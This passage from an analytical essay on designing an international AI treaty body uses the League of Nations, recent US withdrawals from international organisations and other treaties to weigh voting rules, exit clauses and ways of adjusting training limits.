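All these findings are correlations, and states choose the rules that suit them. Suppose governments let a majority decide on road signs but insist on unanimity for weapons. The road sign body will probably last longer and achieve more, mostly because its task is easier. Majority voting in the weapons body might only drive out its strongest member. Similarly, governments give large staffs to bodies they already intend to keep. Exit clauses are more common where members can be outvoted. If those bodies were fragile to begin with, an exit clause could help them survive and still show no benefit in the statistics. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has lasted almost sixty years under consensus, but its members also had a strong alliance to protect.

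### The League of Nations

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations in 1920 to prevent another. The League had a broad purpose and, at its peak, 58 members and about 700 staff. These features are associated with a long life, but the League failed at its main task within twenty years.

Most decisions of the League of Nations required unanimity. In October 1931, after Japanese troops had occupied part of Manchuria, the League's Council voted 13 to 1 that Japan should withdraw them by a set date. Japan cast the only vote against, so the resolution had no legal force. In February 1933 the League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 to approve a report that refused to recognise the puppet state Japan had set up in Manchuria. This time Japan's vote did not count, because the procedure excluded the parties to a dispute. Losing its veto led Japan to announce the next month that it was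 leaving the League, but it kept Manchuria, as it had after the first vote.

After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about fifty members of the League of Nations restricted trade with it, each by its own decision, so the League's unanimity rule did not block sanctions. But they kept selling Italy oil, partly because American companies could have replaced their supplies, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The League lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won. The absence of the United States and the reluctance of Britain and France to risk a war weakened the League's response more than the voting rule did.

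The League of Nations tried to adjust to shifting power. In 1926 it admitted Germany with a permanent seat on the Council. Brazil wanted a permanent seat too, and left when it did not get one. Germany left in 1933 under Hitler, who wanted to overturn the peace settlement the League protected, so no seat or voting rule would have satisfied him for long.

A different design might have brought the United States into the League. Many senators objected to Article 10 of its founding treaty, which obliged members to protect one another's territory. In 1934 the United States joined the International Labour Organization, a sister body that still exists, which set labour standards and could not draw the country into a war. But a League without the duty to protect members would have promised Ethiopia even less. If governments weaken an AI treaty to keep the United States in, junior members need to check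 that the treaty is still worth having.

The League hardly met during the Second World War, and its members dissolved it in April 1946. Debre and Dijkstra count it as dead, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni says the United Nations succeeded it. In a dataset that recorded only whether an organisation existed, the League would have counted as surviving throughout the war.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

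Most of the data on survival end in 2014 or 2015, so they do not cover the largest recent test, the US withdrawals ordered in 2026. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025). On 7 January 2026 he ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the UN climate convention, the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps poorer countries defend their networks. Some of the 66 were informal forums or UN offices that have no members, so the order involves fewer than 66 formal exits.

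The World Health Organization (WHO) shows what can happen when a large donor leaves. Trump announced the United States' withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026 after a year's notice. During that year, the WHO's remaining members adopted the pandemic agreement and agreed to pay higher dues. They also cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the organisation lost many of its staff. Poor countries that relied on the WHO's help lost much more than the departure of one large state out of more than 190 members would suggest.

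Some of these exits may be temporary. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO has survived, but its other members can hardly rely on American money or cooperation.

The United States has stayed in the IMF and the Security Council, where it can block important decisions, but also in the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union, where it has one vote like every other member. It seems to stay in bodies that do something it wants, such as inspecting Iran's nuclear facilities or allocating radio frequencies, so it might also stay in an AI body that gave it early warning of foreign incidents.

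### Ways to adjust to new leaders

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that most international cooperation on AI so far consists of non-binding commitments, which governments have added to the agendas of existing organisations or placed in new ad hoc forums. Governments can revise such commitments quickly because no parliament has to ratify them, but they can also abandon them just as quickly. A binding treaty would last longer but might take years to negotiate. The leading AI model can change within weeks, so the treaty's drafters would have to decide in advance how members could adjust it.

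| Method | What happens | Earlier case | Main danger for an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement | Members set temporary rules and negotiate permanent ones later | Intelsat's first agreement | The rules expire with nothing to replace them, or whoever they favour stalls |
| Scheduled review | Members reconsider the rules at fixed intervals | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Frequent reviews keep reopening settled questions |
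| Automatic reweighting | A formula changes the members' votes | The Council of the European Union | States compete for whatever the formula rewards |
| Exit with notice | A member may leave after a waiting period | The League of Nations, with two years' notice | The leaving state uses the period to get ahead |

An interim agreement needs a rule for what happens when it expires. Intelsat's temporary rules stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them. By contrast, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026 with no successor. For AI, keeping the old limits in force would be safer, even if the state they favour then has less reason to negotiate.

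A body can survive a failed review if its old rules continue when members disagree. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. Their conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text, but the treaty's duties continued. Frequent reviews still add risk. If each review has a one in ten chance of ending an AI body, annual reviews leave it a 59 per cent chance of surviving five years (0.9<sup>5</sup>), whereas a single review in the fifth year leaves it a 90 per cent chance. States that expect a body to end soon also have less reason to keep its rules.

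If a formula adjusts votes automatically, members don't have to bargain over each change. Under the EU's Treaty of Nice, governments negotiated each country's number of votes. According to Forethought, the later Treaty of Lisbon replaced this with a formula that requires most decisions to have the support of at least 55 per cent of the members, representing 65 per cent of the population. The formula works partly because populations change slowly and governments don't raise their birth rates to gain votes.

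If an international body gave the most votes to the state with the best AI model, control of the body could pass between the United States and China several times a year. Each government would dispute the tests used to compare models and press its companies to release new ones sooner, so the voting rule would encourage the race the body was meant to slow. Votes based on computing power would change less often, but they would still reward states for building more of it.

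Averaging would make changes in voting power more gradual. Suppose a state's share of the world's AI computing power jumps from 20 to 50 per cent and stays there. If its votes followed a three-year average, they would rise to 30 per cent after one year, 40 after two and 50 after three. Members would also need to avoid voting thresholds close to any state's share. If a proposal can be blocked with 35 per cent of the votes and China has 34, members will dispute every revision of the figures because it could give China a veto.

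Exit clauses give members some warning, but only if the leaving state respects them. In March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If an AI treaty required a year's notice, a leaving state would have time to train a new generation of models, so training limits and inspections would have to continue until the last day. Even then, the state could spend the year building data centres and start training the day after it left.

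A treaty can revise its technical limits more often than its members' voting rights. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, provided that majorities of both the richer and the developing countries agree. The change binds every party about six months later without new ratification, because governments accepted the procedure when they joined. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to update its testing methods and the size of training runs it covers.

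If tightening the limit on training required a majority of the states that host frontier developers, the United States and China would each have a veto. The treaty could partly avoid this by lowering the limit by a fixed proportion every year, to keep up with more efficient training methods, unless members agreed to stop. The two powers would then negotiate the rate once, before signing, and the limit would keep falling even if they later deadlocked.
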